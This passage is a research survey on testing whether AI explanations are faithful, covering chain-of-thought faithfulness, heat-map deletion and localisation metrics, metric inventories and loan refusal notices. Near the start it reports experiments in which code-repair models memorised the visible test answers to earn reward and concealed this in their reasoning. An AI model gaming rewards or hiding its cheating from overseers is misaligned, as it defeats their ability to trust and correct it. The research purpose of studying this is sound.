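Jia and colleagues made the gradient measures their main evidence on completeness and necessity, both because of this check and because the KL measure of completeness became erratic when a model was nearly certain of its answer. They did not use any of the measures as a training reward. Their methods keep the reward for correct answers but change how the model learns from it. In one method, CoT Gradient, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the changes in the model's weights.

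Selecting measures this way is risky because the check compared only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have a one-in-two chance of ranking them correctly. The two gradient measures also aren't independent evidence, since a larger share for the reasoning usually means a smaller share for the prompt. Both add up responses over tokens, so longer reasoning may score better just because it has more tokens. The standard they had to match came from a hint test that used language-model judges.

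Using the chosen measures to evaluate the training adds another risk, because CoT Gradient restricts gradients during training and so might improve gradient-based scores more than faithfulness. Jia and colleagues therefore needed evidence from behaviour, and they provide some. They trained models to repair code under a reward that the models could earn by memorising the answers to the visible tests. After ordinary training, the models did this and almost never revealed it in their reasoning. With CoT Gradient, the models still cheated, but their reasoning usually showed the memorised answers. A method that blocked gradients between the answer and the prompt left the cheating almost as hidden as ordinary training did.

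In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on faithfulness measures, one measure at a time. They sampled several chains of thought per question, scored them with the chosen measure, and trained the models to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. Four of the measures alter the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. Training on one of these four improved another of them in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another. Both results are better than the half expected by chance, but a developer who trained on one of these measures could easily make another worse.

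Training on a measure based on unlearning steps transferred more reliably and improved the text-based measures in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues left out the hint test, citing Young's finding that its results depend on how the judge recognises an acknowledgement of the hint.

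## Image heat maps: rankings that depend on how the test is set up

The result of a hint test depends on the judge. Most tests of image heat maps instead compute a score from a network's outputs, but that score also depends on how the test is set up. Unlike a word deleted from a review, a pixel removed from a photograph has to be replaced with something, and the choice of replacement can change which explanation method scores best.

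### Deletion and insertion

Suppose a network labels a photograph "husky" with confidence 0.9, and an explanation method produces a heat map for that label. If an evaluator cuts the photograph into five equal patches, the two most popular tests work as follows. (Real tests use many more steps.)

1. Rank the patches from hottest to coldest on the heat map.
2. For the deletion test, paint the patches black in that order and record the network's confidence after each one.
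3. For the insertion test, start with an all-black image and restore the patches in the same order.
4. Plot confidence against the share of the image changed, and take the area under each curve.

| Patches changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Confidence, insertion | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each step covers a fifth of the image, so the area is 0.2 times the sum of the average confidence in each step:

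deletion = 0.2 × (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.32

insertion = 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.55 + 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.90) = 0.66

Higher insertion scores are better, as are lower deletion scores, because the model's confidence should drop sharply once the important patches are gone. The tests resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text, averaged over highlights of every length.

### How the fill-in value picks the winner

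Black is one possible fill-in value, meaning whatever replaces a removed part of the image (papers call it the baseline). Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, posted in December 2025, tried 11 fill-in values, including random noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. They scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet-50, a standard classifier. The deletion test's ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill-in value.

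The same thing happens in a model simple enough to work out by hand. Let the output be a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … Painting pixel i black lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best deletion order starts with the largest product. Integrated Gradients and occlusion both produce this order. If the fill-in instead darkens each pixel by the same small amount c, deleting pixel i lowers the output by c·wᵢ, so the best order starts with the largest weight. Saliency, the plain gradient, produces this order.

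For example, pixel A has brightness 0.9 and weight 2, and pixel B has brightness 0.2 and weight 4. Turning A black lowers the output by 1.8, and turning B black lowers it by 0.8, so under this test a heat map should rank A first. If each pixel is instead darkened by 0.1, the output falls by 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so B should rank first. Both heat maps describe the model correctly. The first shows how much each pixel contributed to the output, and the second shows how strongly the output responds to a change in each pixel.

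Picard and colleagues prove their version for random noise between 0 and 1 added to the pixels. The proof seems to contain a sign error, because such noise brightens pixels on average, which raises the output wherever the weight is positive. Saliency's order would then give the worst deletion score, not the best. Their broader conclusion still holds, since the best order still depends only on the weights, not on the products.

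Insertion rankings changed much less with the fill-in value, but that doesn't necessarily make insertion the better test. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was out-of-distribution for the network, compared with about 20% of the deletion score. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of filler, and Picard and colleagues suggest that it favours methods that quickly make the image look normal to the network again. If so, the rankings are stable because they mostly measure how the network recovers from unusual input.

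Combining the tests doesn't solve the problem either. In 2024, Blücher and others proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which gives 0.34 in the example above, and found this more stable. Picard and colleagues later found it as unstable as the separate scores once they included fill-in values that remove more information.

One study looked for a value to fill in the deleted parts of an image that would remove information while keeping the image familiar to the network. It measured removal by how far the network's outputs fell, and familiarity by comparing the network's internal representation of the altered image with that of the nearest training image. Among the standard fill-in values, those that removed more information also made the image less familiar. The network didn't treat most of these values as empty, since it still confidently named a class when an image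 contained nothing but filler.

Filling deleted regions with realistic generated content can give a correct heat map a bad score. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct heat map will highlight the snow, and a deletion test will remove it first. But the image generator may fill the gap with more snow, so the network's confidence stays high when the test expects it to drop.

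Picard and colleagues therefore compute a separate fill-in image for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are close to zero, while keeping its balance of coarse and fine detail typical of the dataset. The resulting images removed information more efficiently than the standard choices and stayed closer to the training images. This improvement doesn't show that the methods that score best with the new fill-in are the most faithful. Showing that would take a test with a known answer. Because each network gets its own fill-in, the test also changes when two networks are compared.

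### Metrics for the same property

Deletion and insertion are two of many faithfulness metrics. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built a benchmark called LATEC to find out how far such metrics agree. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics on photographs, medical scans and 3D shapes, with several networks for each, making 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, six stability and three complexity, meaning how concise an explanation is.

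The table shows how four of the 17 methods rank on images, where 1 is best. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many starting images. LRP Attention combines a network's attention weights with relevance scores passed back from the output. All five metrics remove or restore parts of the image in order of importance. They differ mainly in the size of those parts and in what fills the gaps.

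| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Region perturbation | ROAD | IROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| LRP Attention | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 12 |

LRP Attention ranks first on two respected metrics and 16th on a third, so both a supporter and a critic could find a ranking to cite. Part of this spread may come from the networks tested, because LRP Attention runs only on transformers, while the scores for the other three methods also cover older architectures. But the choice of networks can't explain why Integrated Gradients ranks fifth on insertion and 14th on deletion.

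For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics of the same property agreed on the method's rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, the metrics usually passed this test for Kernel SHAP, which most faithfulness metrics ranked near the bottom, and for Expected Gradients. For occlusion and three other methods, they passed in only about 27% of cases. A test on three to eleven ranks can easily miss moderate agreement, so the other 73% aren't all due to chance alone.

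Agreement between metrics can also mislead. The three complexity metrics almost always agreed, but they rated compact, blob-like heat maps as more complex than scattered dots. Klein and colleagues think this is because all three treat every pixel separately and ignore whether highlighted pixels are adjacent. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) had already compared 14 metrics and found some so highly correlated that they may be redundant. It also scored dummy methods, such as random heat maps, a test that can reveal an unreliable metric even when other metrics agree with it.

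*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, October 2026) found more agreement on scanned documents such as receipts and forms. The study applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods on eight datasets. Five of the faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with each other, but two, Monotonicity and Infidelity, correlated with none of the others.

Monotonicity and Infidelity captured almost nothing, so this result doesn't show that they measure a neglected side of faithfulness. Monotonicity gives 1 if the model's confidence moves in the same direction at every step and 0 otherwise. In the husky example, a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 at one step would be enough for a 0. Most explanations scored 0, so the metric could hardly tell the methods apart. Infidelity gave almost identical scores to nearly all of them.

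The agreement among the other five is weaker evidence than it looks. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method, but it builds its explanations by replacing parts of the document with the same fill-in values that the metrics use. This gives it the kind of advantage that Zhou and Shah described for text.

Saifullah and colleagues chose the fill-in values that harmed the model's performance least, assuming that every candidate removes information and that any extra harm comes from the strangeness of the altered image. Picard and colleagues' experiments suggest that this choice is risky, because the values that do the least harm may also leave the most information behind.

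### Localisation scores

Localisation scores compare a heat map with a region that people have marked, such as the outline of the husky or a tumour, so they need no fill-in values. The pointing game checks whether the hottest pixel lies inside the region. Its energy-based version measures the share of the total heat that lies inside it. If the hottest pixel is on the husky's nose but 70% of the heat lies on the snow, the pointing game gives 1 and the energy-based version gives 0.3.

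The shape of the marked region also matters. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues scored 13 methods on eight networks using 1,000 photographs. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse blobs from a network's late layers, got a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game on three networks. But the target was a rectangle around the object, and the rectangles were so large on average that a random point scored about 0.6. Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of heat inside the object's exact outline. On this measure, Grad-CAM scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on the same three networks, compared with 0.18 for a random map.

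They conclude that Grad-CAM's dominance was largely an artefact of the rectangle. This is only partly right, because they changed the shape and the formula at the same time. The ranking of the methods also changed less than the gaps between their scores. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under noise, matched or beat Grad-CAM on four of the eight networks in the pointing game and on five under the new score.

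Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, a paper from November 2026, varied such settings systematically. They turned each marked region into four shapes: the full region, its boundary, a box around it and a point inside it. They then scored four methods with four localisation metrics, once on the full heat map and once after keeping only the hottest 10% of it. Averaging their standardised scores over the four shapes gives:

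| Method | Brain MRI, full map | Brain MRI, hottest 10% | Chest CT, full map | Chest CT, hottest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.07 | 1.08 | −0.68 | −0.22 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.29 | 0.36 | −0.65 | −0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.75 | −0.87 | 0.43 | −0.34 |
| Saliency | −0.46 | −0.57 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

In each column, zero is the average and higher is better. On brain scans, Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine pixel detail to Grad-CAM's blobs, scores highest on full maps, but Grad-CAM scores highest once the fainter parts are removed. On chest scans, Saliency scores highest either way, but Integrated Gradients falls from second place to last when the fainter parts are removed. Only 50 chest scans had marked regions, so small gaps in those columns mean little.

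For each method, Karagoz and colleagues also ranked the four shapes by how well the heat maps matched them. On chest scans, the rankings from full and trimmed maps had an average Kendall's τ of −0.17, and the best-matching shape changed for three of the four methods. An evaluator choosing the best-matching shape for a method will therefore often choose a different one after trimming the maps.

### The same reward whatever the model used

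Localisation scores have a more basic problem that better settings wouldn't fix. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores reward a heat map for covering the labelled object whether or not the model used it. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly by different means.) Suppose one network recognises huskies by the animal and another by the snow, and both are right on every test photograph. A heat map of the dog gets the top score for both networks, although it is false for the second. The score therefore rewards methods for hiding a difference that would matter to someone choosing between the networks.

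Their alternative, AXE, scores an explanation by whether the features it names are enough to predict the model's output. For a credit model, it works as follows:

1. Take the explanation for one applicant and keep its top features, perhaps just one.
2. Find the applicants in the dataset who are most similar on those features alone.
3. Guess the model's decision for the first applicant from its decisions for these neighbours.
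4. Repeat for every applicant. The score is the share of correct guesses.

If the model's decision depends on gender and the explanation lists gender, the neighbours share the applicant's gender and so get the same decision. If the explanation lists the purpose of the loan instead, the neighbours include men and women, and the guess is often wrong. AXE uses only real records, so it needs no fill-in values or marked regions.

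Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models built to deceive LIME or SHAP. Each model decides by gender or race on real records but behaves differently on the artificial ones that LIME or SHAP generates, so these methods attribute its decisions to a harmless feature. AXE gave the true explanation a higher score than the false ones for all ten models. A metric that alters the most important feature and measures the change in output failed to do so for three of them, and one that alters the unimportant features failed for seven. On one credit model, AXE gave the true explanation 1.00 and the false one 0.68, while the metric that alters the most important feature gave them 0.032 and 0.148.

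This is strong evidence against that particular trick, but the objection to localisation scores still partly applies to AXE. The only information AXE uses about the model is its outputs on the dataset, so if the animal network and the snow network give the same answer for every photograph, AXE must give any explanation the same score for both. It also rewards features that merely correlate with the real reason. If postcodes in the data almost reveal race, an explanation that names postcode will score nearly as well as one that names race. The experiments also used tables of data, where "similar on this feature" has a clear meaning that it lacks for individual pixels.

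### Noise, settings and different properties

When two scores disagree about a heat map, the right response depends on the cause, which is sometimes noise. Faithfulness Correlation hides random groups of pixels and checks whether the network's output falls most when the heat map marks the hidden pixels as important. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, scores for individual images typically differed from the average by about 0.23, but the averages only ranged from −0.07 to 0.09. Each group covered less than half a percent of the image, so hiding it probably changed very little. With 1,000 images, a gap between two methods on one network may still be real, but the methods didn't keep a consistent order across the eight networks (p = 0.57). An average reported without its spread, or for only one network, hides this variation, but repeating the test on new images and other networks would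 reveal it.

Repeating a test cannot remove disagreement caused by its settings, because each version of the test can give a perfectly repeatable answer. When a claim is about the network, even the explanation method can count as a setting. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) measured how much heat maps of chest X-rays from early in training overlapped with those from late in training. With LayerCAM, the network InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201, by 0.78 to 0.70. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 led by 0.69 to 0.64. A developer could truthfully report 0.78 for InceptionV3 and leave out 0.64, and Elangovan and Ting warn about this kind of selective reporting. Readers can see the problem only if the report also says how the score changes under other reasonable settings.

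Scores can also disagree because they measure different properties, so both can be right. On one transformer in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, Attention Rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers, was the most stable method but scored only 0.64 in the pointing game, barely above the score for a random point. Its heat maps are nearly flat, so there is little in them that could change. Someone who read only the stability score would think the explanation was reliable when it shows almost nothing.

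This last kind of disagreement can be useful. If a heat map scores well on deletion but badly on localisation, and the result holds for several fill-in values, the network may be relying on the snow instead of the husky. Averaging the two scores would give a mediocre number and hide this evidence.

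## Why explanation studies use so many different measures

Klein and colleagues compared 20 metrics for heat maps, a small fraction of those proposed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) compiled the fullest inventory in their review *Unifying VXAI*. VXAI is their abbreviation for the evaluation of explainable AI. They looked for automatic metrics for every kind of explanation and found more than 400.

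### More than 400 metrics in 41 groups

A keyword search would have missed most of these metrics, because researchers usually introduce them in papers about new explanation methods and have no shared vocabulary for them. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore used databases, last searched in January 2025, mainly to find earlier surveys, then followed references back to the papers that had proposed the metrics. By their count, they reviewed 1,459 papers. They read more than 850 in full and kept 362, only 6 of which came directly from the database search. Because they left out papers that only reused an existing metric or tested explanations only on people, the inventory shows which metrics researchers have proposed but not which they use most.

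They merged similar metrics into 41 groups and classified each group by the property it measures, the kinds of explanation it suits, and how much it interferes with the model or its inputs. Their seven properties are faithfulness (which they call fidelity), plausibility, brevity, stability under small changes, identical results on repeated runs, coverage (whether every output gets an explanation), and efficiency.

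Eighteen groups measure faithfulness, and another three partly do. Twelve measure plausibility, two measure coverage, two measure repeatability, and one measures efficiency. Having few groups doesn't necessarily mean a property is neglected. The one efficiency group, computing time, draws on 34 papers, and there is little need for another measure because anyone can time a program. Faithfulness has so many measures partly because none is generally accepted.

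The uneven coverage of different kinds of explanation is more worrying. Twenty-five groups of measures suit feature attributions, but Dembinsky and colleagues found direct support in the literature for using only two groups on free-text explanations, the kind that language models write.

The third classification runs from tests that never touch the model to tests that need a specially built one:

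| What the test requires | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the explanation and the input | 13 | Counting the highlighted words |
| The model's outputs or activations | 13 | Checking that a counterfactual really changes the decision |
| Altered inputs | 7 | Comprehensiveness |
| An altered model | 6 | Retraining after removing the highlighted parts |
| Data or a model with a known answer | 2 | Looking for planted words |

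Dembinsky and colleagues find tests of faithfulness in every row, including the first. Their finding for the first row is hard to accept because a score that never uses the model can't measure faithfulness, as Schuff's thought experiment showed.

The group of measures with the most references, 119, compares explanations with an answer that people marked or that researchers built into the data. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that when people marked the answer, the comparison tends to measure plausibility instead of faithfulness. The next largest group, with 75 references, includes deletion tests.

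### Levels of testing and lists of properties

Researchers had tried to put evaluation in order long before this. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished three levels:

- Experts use the explanations in their real work, as when doctors diagnose patients with them.
- Lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation.
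- Nobody takes part, and a formula stands in for quality, such as the number of features an explanation uses.

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" considers formulas for scoring explanations most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated. It also allows them for immature methods and where experiments would be unethical. The paper acknowledges that researchers may be tempted to start with a formula, because even simple experiments with people take time and money and may need ethical approval. It also notes that once someone has written down a proxy for explanation quality, improving explanations becomes an optimisation problem. Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, applies to that situation.

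*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) divides explanation quality into twelve properties. Six concern an explanation's content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity (whether it distinguishes this output from others) and covariate complexity (how hard its features are to understand). Three concern its presentation: compactness, composition and confidence (whether it includes a statement of how certain it is). The last three concern the user: context, coherence with what the user already believes, and controllability.

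The two lists divide faithfulness differently. Nauta and colleagues separate correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). Dembinsky and colleagues merge the two because they consider them too hard to measure separately. Nauta's catalogue illustrates this difficulty, since it lists deleting features one by one mainly under correctness but deleting all the important features at once under completeness.

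### How often researchers test explanations on people

Nauta and colleagues also examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers supported the method only with examples, which authors can pick for their appeal. About 58% used quantitative tests. Of these roughly 180 papers, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence, which is close to plausibility. Only 22% of all the papers tested the method on users, and fewer than a quarter of those, about one paper in twenty overall, involved experts in a real application.

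Two newer reviews give lower figures for testing on people:

| Review | Papers examined | Share that tested explanations on people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 from twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a general database, over about a decade | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences, 2023–2024 | 11% |

The 0.7% comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "user" or "human" just before words such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview". The search matched 253 papers, 128 of which had tested an explanation method on people. The 0.7% is almost certainly too low, because the search terms did not include "study" and would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study". Suh and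 colleagues point out that even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 7%.

Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many measured little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one. The experiments on satisfaction showed that people can approve of an explanation that doesn't help them.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) got the 11% figure in *Position* by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 questions about each paper. They checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22. If the model gets about one answer in eight wrong, a figure as small as 11% could be much too high or much too low. The three reviews also chose their papers differently, so the drop from 22% to 11% doesn't show that testing on people has declined. But even by the highest estimate, more than three-quarters of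 papers included no test on people.

Automatic testing is far more common. According to the same survey, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 77% proposed a new explanation method. Another 17%, or about 100 papers in two years at three conferences, proposed a new metric. Only 11% formally defined what they wanted an explanation to achieve.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twelve had evaluated explanations with quantitative metrics and four with user studies. Eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it, and fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small and probably leans towards people who find explanations useful.

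### Recurring problems in the surveys

In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, compared eleven surveys of explanation metrics and listed five recurring problems. Examples of each are easy to find:

- Authors introduce a metric without declaring which property it measures. A pointing-game score could mean that a heat map looks right to people or that it reflects the network, and readers need to know which its authors intend.
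- Authors report results without the conditions under which they hold. A deletion score means little without the fill-in value.
- Few authors test how sensitive or stable a new metric is. Researchers were already using TPP to compare sparse autoencoders when Chanin showed how noisy its scores were.
- Authors rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreement between metrics. If a paper printed only the two metrics on which LRP Attention ranked first, readers would not learn that it came 16th on another.
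- Many metrics have no available code. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* examined toolkits for data such as heart recordings, and that 2026 review found only one metric that two of the toolkits both implemented.

Gipiškis and Kurasova don't say how they chose the eleven surveys or how common each problem is. Their list also isn't independent of the reviews above, because the eleven include Nauta's and Dembinsky's.

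They separately describe two kinds of confusion over names. In one, researchers give the same property different names. Nauta and colleagues use "continuity" for the requirement that similar inputs get similar explanations, but Dembinsky and colleagues found others calling it "stability" or "robustness". Someone who searches for only one of these names will miss relevant work.

The other form is more misleading, because readers may compare numbers that measure different things. "Consistency" can mean that a method gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same input, or that it gives the same explanations for two models trained on the same data. Suppose one of two such models recognises huskies by the animal and the other by the snow. A method that correctly shows this difference may be perfectly consistent in the first sense but inconsistent in the second.

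"Fidelity" is just as ambiguous. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) uses two versions. Ground-truth fidelity is the share of the explanation's top features that are also the model's top features, and it applies to models whose true feature weights are known. If a loan model relies most on income, debt and age, and the explanation lists income, debt and postcode, the score is two-thirds. Prediction-gap fidelity measures how much the prediction changes when the features that the explanation treats as unimportant are changed slightly. Readers can tell the two apart because the paper uses their full names, but they couldn't if another paper reported either one simply as "fidelity".

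### Causes with evidence and causes without

The most common explanation for this variety is the lack of ground truth. Nobody can look up a large network's real reasons, so researchers measure proxies, and there are many to choose from. The lack of ground truth is well established. The claim that it causes the variety is an inference, but a reasonable one, because known answers do help researchers discard bad metrics. Chanin, for instance, used artificial data in the case against SCR and TPP. But metrics can give different results even when the answers are known. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024), the explanations were perfect by construction, yet four metrics gave them different scores, none of them perfect.

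Different kinds of explanation require some different measures, and this cause has the most direct evidence. Of Dembinsky's 41 groups, 19 suit only one kind of explanation. For example, counting highlighted pixels works for heat maps but not for counterfactuals, which need other checks, such as whether a proposed change to a loan application is realistic. But Dembinsky and colleagues judge that 17 groups could apply to free text, although only two have direct support, so much of the separation may come from researchers working in isolation. The kind of explanation also cannot account for the many rival deletion tests for heat maps.

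People also want explanations for different purposes. In Moshkovitz's survey, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug a model (they could choose several answers). Liedeker's experiment showed that people wanted different things from explanations about mushrooms than from explanations about obesity. It is less clear whether authors choose their metrics with a purpose in mind, since only 11% of papers formally define what an explanation should achieve.

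Cost is an obvious reason to prefer automatic tests to experiments with people, but the evidence for it is thin. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer it only as an anecdotal explanation, and they note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences. Recruiting participants presumably costs researchers there about as much, so training and reviewers' expectations probably matter too. Cost also doesn't explain why researchers use so many different automatic tests.

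The least flattering explanation is that authors pick whichever metric favours their own method. They certainly have the opportunity. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, scored three explanation methods on images of handwritten digits, once replacing pixels with random noise and once with blur. Both choices are common in published work. LRP passes relevance scores back through the network's layers, and lower scores are better:

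| Method | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Switching from noise to blur moves LRP from last place to first. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe how an author could deliberately search for such settings, considering only those that reviewers already accept and choosing the one that most improves their own method's score relative to its rivals'. These tests usually have at least four settings: how many pixels to replace at a time, what to replace them with, how to turn the results into one number, and how to rescale the heat map. With three acceptable options for each, an author has 3⁴ = 81 versions of one metric to choose from.

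This proves that authors could manipulate their results, but not that they do. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, comes closer to describing actual behaviour. He observes that papers on new counterfactual methods generally show them beating older ones on selected metrics, and that many methods directly optimise specific measures. But this is an expert's impression rather than a count, and there could be an innocent explanation. Someone who builds a method to change as few features as possible will naturally measure how many features it changes. To detect selective reporting, researchers would have to compare the metrics that authors computed with the ones they reported.

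### Useful variety and harmful confusion

Having several measures does no harm if readers know what each one tests. In the film review where either "superb" or "loved" was enough for a positive label, highlighting only "superb" scored well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness, and both scores were correct. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds the same difference among definitions of faithfulness. Some require that an explanation leave out nothing important, some that it include nothing unimportant, and some require both. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination has more reason to worry about omissions, while a developer deciding what to fix may worry more about being misled by unimportant features.

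*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that we should expect several measures, because the general idea of faithfulness leaves the choice of measure open. But that defence covers only differences that authors choose and can justify, not measurement error or two formulas that share a name by accident.

Nishankar and colleagues blame undisclosed or inconsistent settings for many of the conflicting findings about heat maps, since studies differ in their fill-in values, datasets and thresholds. If every study used the same settings, the results would be comparable but not necessarily correct, because any one fill-in value can favour some methods over others. Gipiškis and Kurasova instead propose an evaluation card on which researchers would declare their assumptions while still choosing their own metric.

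Dembinsky's review sorted metrics into 41 groups by how they work but didn't run them, so the groups can't show how much of the current variety is justified. Metrics that work alike can still disagree, as several did in Klein's benchmark.

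## Loan refusal notices: choosing between contradictory tests of faithfulness

If people want explanations for different purposes, evaluators might be able to use the purpose to choose among conflicting metrics. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) tries this approach on the notice a US lender sends when it refuses someone a loan. The law gives some guidance on what this explanation is for and what it must contain.

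### The duty to give principal reasons

Since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976, US lenders have had to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

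Notices can be very short. According to the CFPB, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

The duty to give reasons for a refusal has two purposes, and both depend on the reasons being faithful. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. This deterrent fails if a lender can refuse someone because of race and blame a short credit history. The other purpose is educational, to help applicants improve their finances or correct errors in their records. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history that mentions applicants learning that they had changed jobs too recently or were already over-extended. A convincing but false reason would lead applicants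 to fix the wrong problem.

The CFPB stated in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty also applies to decisions made by complex algorithms, but withdrew that guidance in 2025. In July 2026, the regulation stopped covering disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral policy harms a protected group (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither change affected the duty to give accurate reasons.

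### Tests that rank the same explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one output of one model, the first test strictly prefers one explanation and the second strictly prefers another. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two removal scores from ERASER, are an example. Suppose a model scores how strongly an application supports refusal, using three features:

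| Features the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| a, b and c | 0.9 |
| a | 0.9 |
| b and c | 0.9 |
| a and b | 0.8 |
| c | 0.3 |

One explanation names only a, and another names only c.

sufficiency of {a} = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

sufficiency of {c} = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

comprehensiveness of {a} = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

comprehensiveness of {c} = 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1

{a} ranks higher on sufficiency, where lower scores are better, while {c} ranks higher on comprehensiveness, where higher scores are better. Both results are correct. Feature a is enough for a refusal, but b and c would have led to the same score without it. Feature c gives little support alone, but removing it lowers the score slightly.

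This model behaves oddly in one respect, because adding b to a lowers the score. Shanklin and colleagues show that such behaviour isn't necessary. In their example, adding a feature never lowers the score, which is 20 when all four features are present. Each explanation gives the four features numbers, and the removal tests use the two features with the highest numbers:

| Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
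|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation wins one test, so a lender could defend any of the three by choosing the right one.

Two tests are rank-non-equivalent if they rank even one pair in opposite orders, so the proof doesn't show how often they disagree. The evidence that disagreement is common comes from benchmarks such as Klein's comparison of heat-map metrics.

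### Three choices in every test

Infidelity, the third test in the table, comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*. It treats an explanation as a prediction of how far the model's score will fall when the input changes:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

Suppose an explanation assigns 0.3 to every ten percentage points of credit limit in use and 0.5 to every late payment. If an applicant used 20 points less of the limit and had one fewer late payment, the explanation would predict that the score falls by 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1. If the score actually falls by 1.5, the squared error is 0.16. The test averages these squared errors over many random changes. In the table, the first explanation has an infidelity of 0 because removing each feature separately lowers the score by exactly the 12, 3, 2 and 1 that it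 assigns.

Shanklin and colleagues describe every test by three choices: which comparisons it makes, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how it combines the results. They rebuild eight metrics in this form, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Three of them are:

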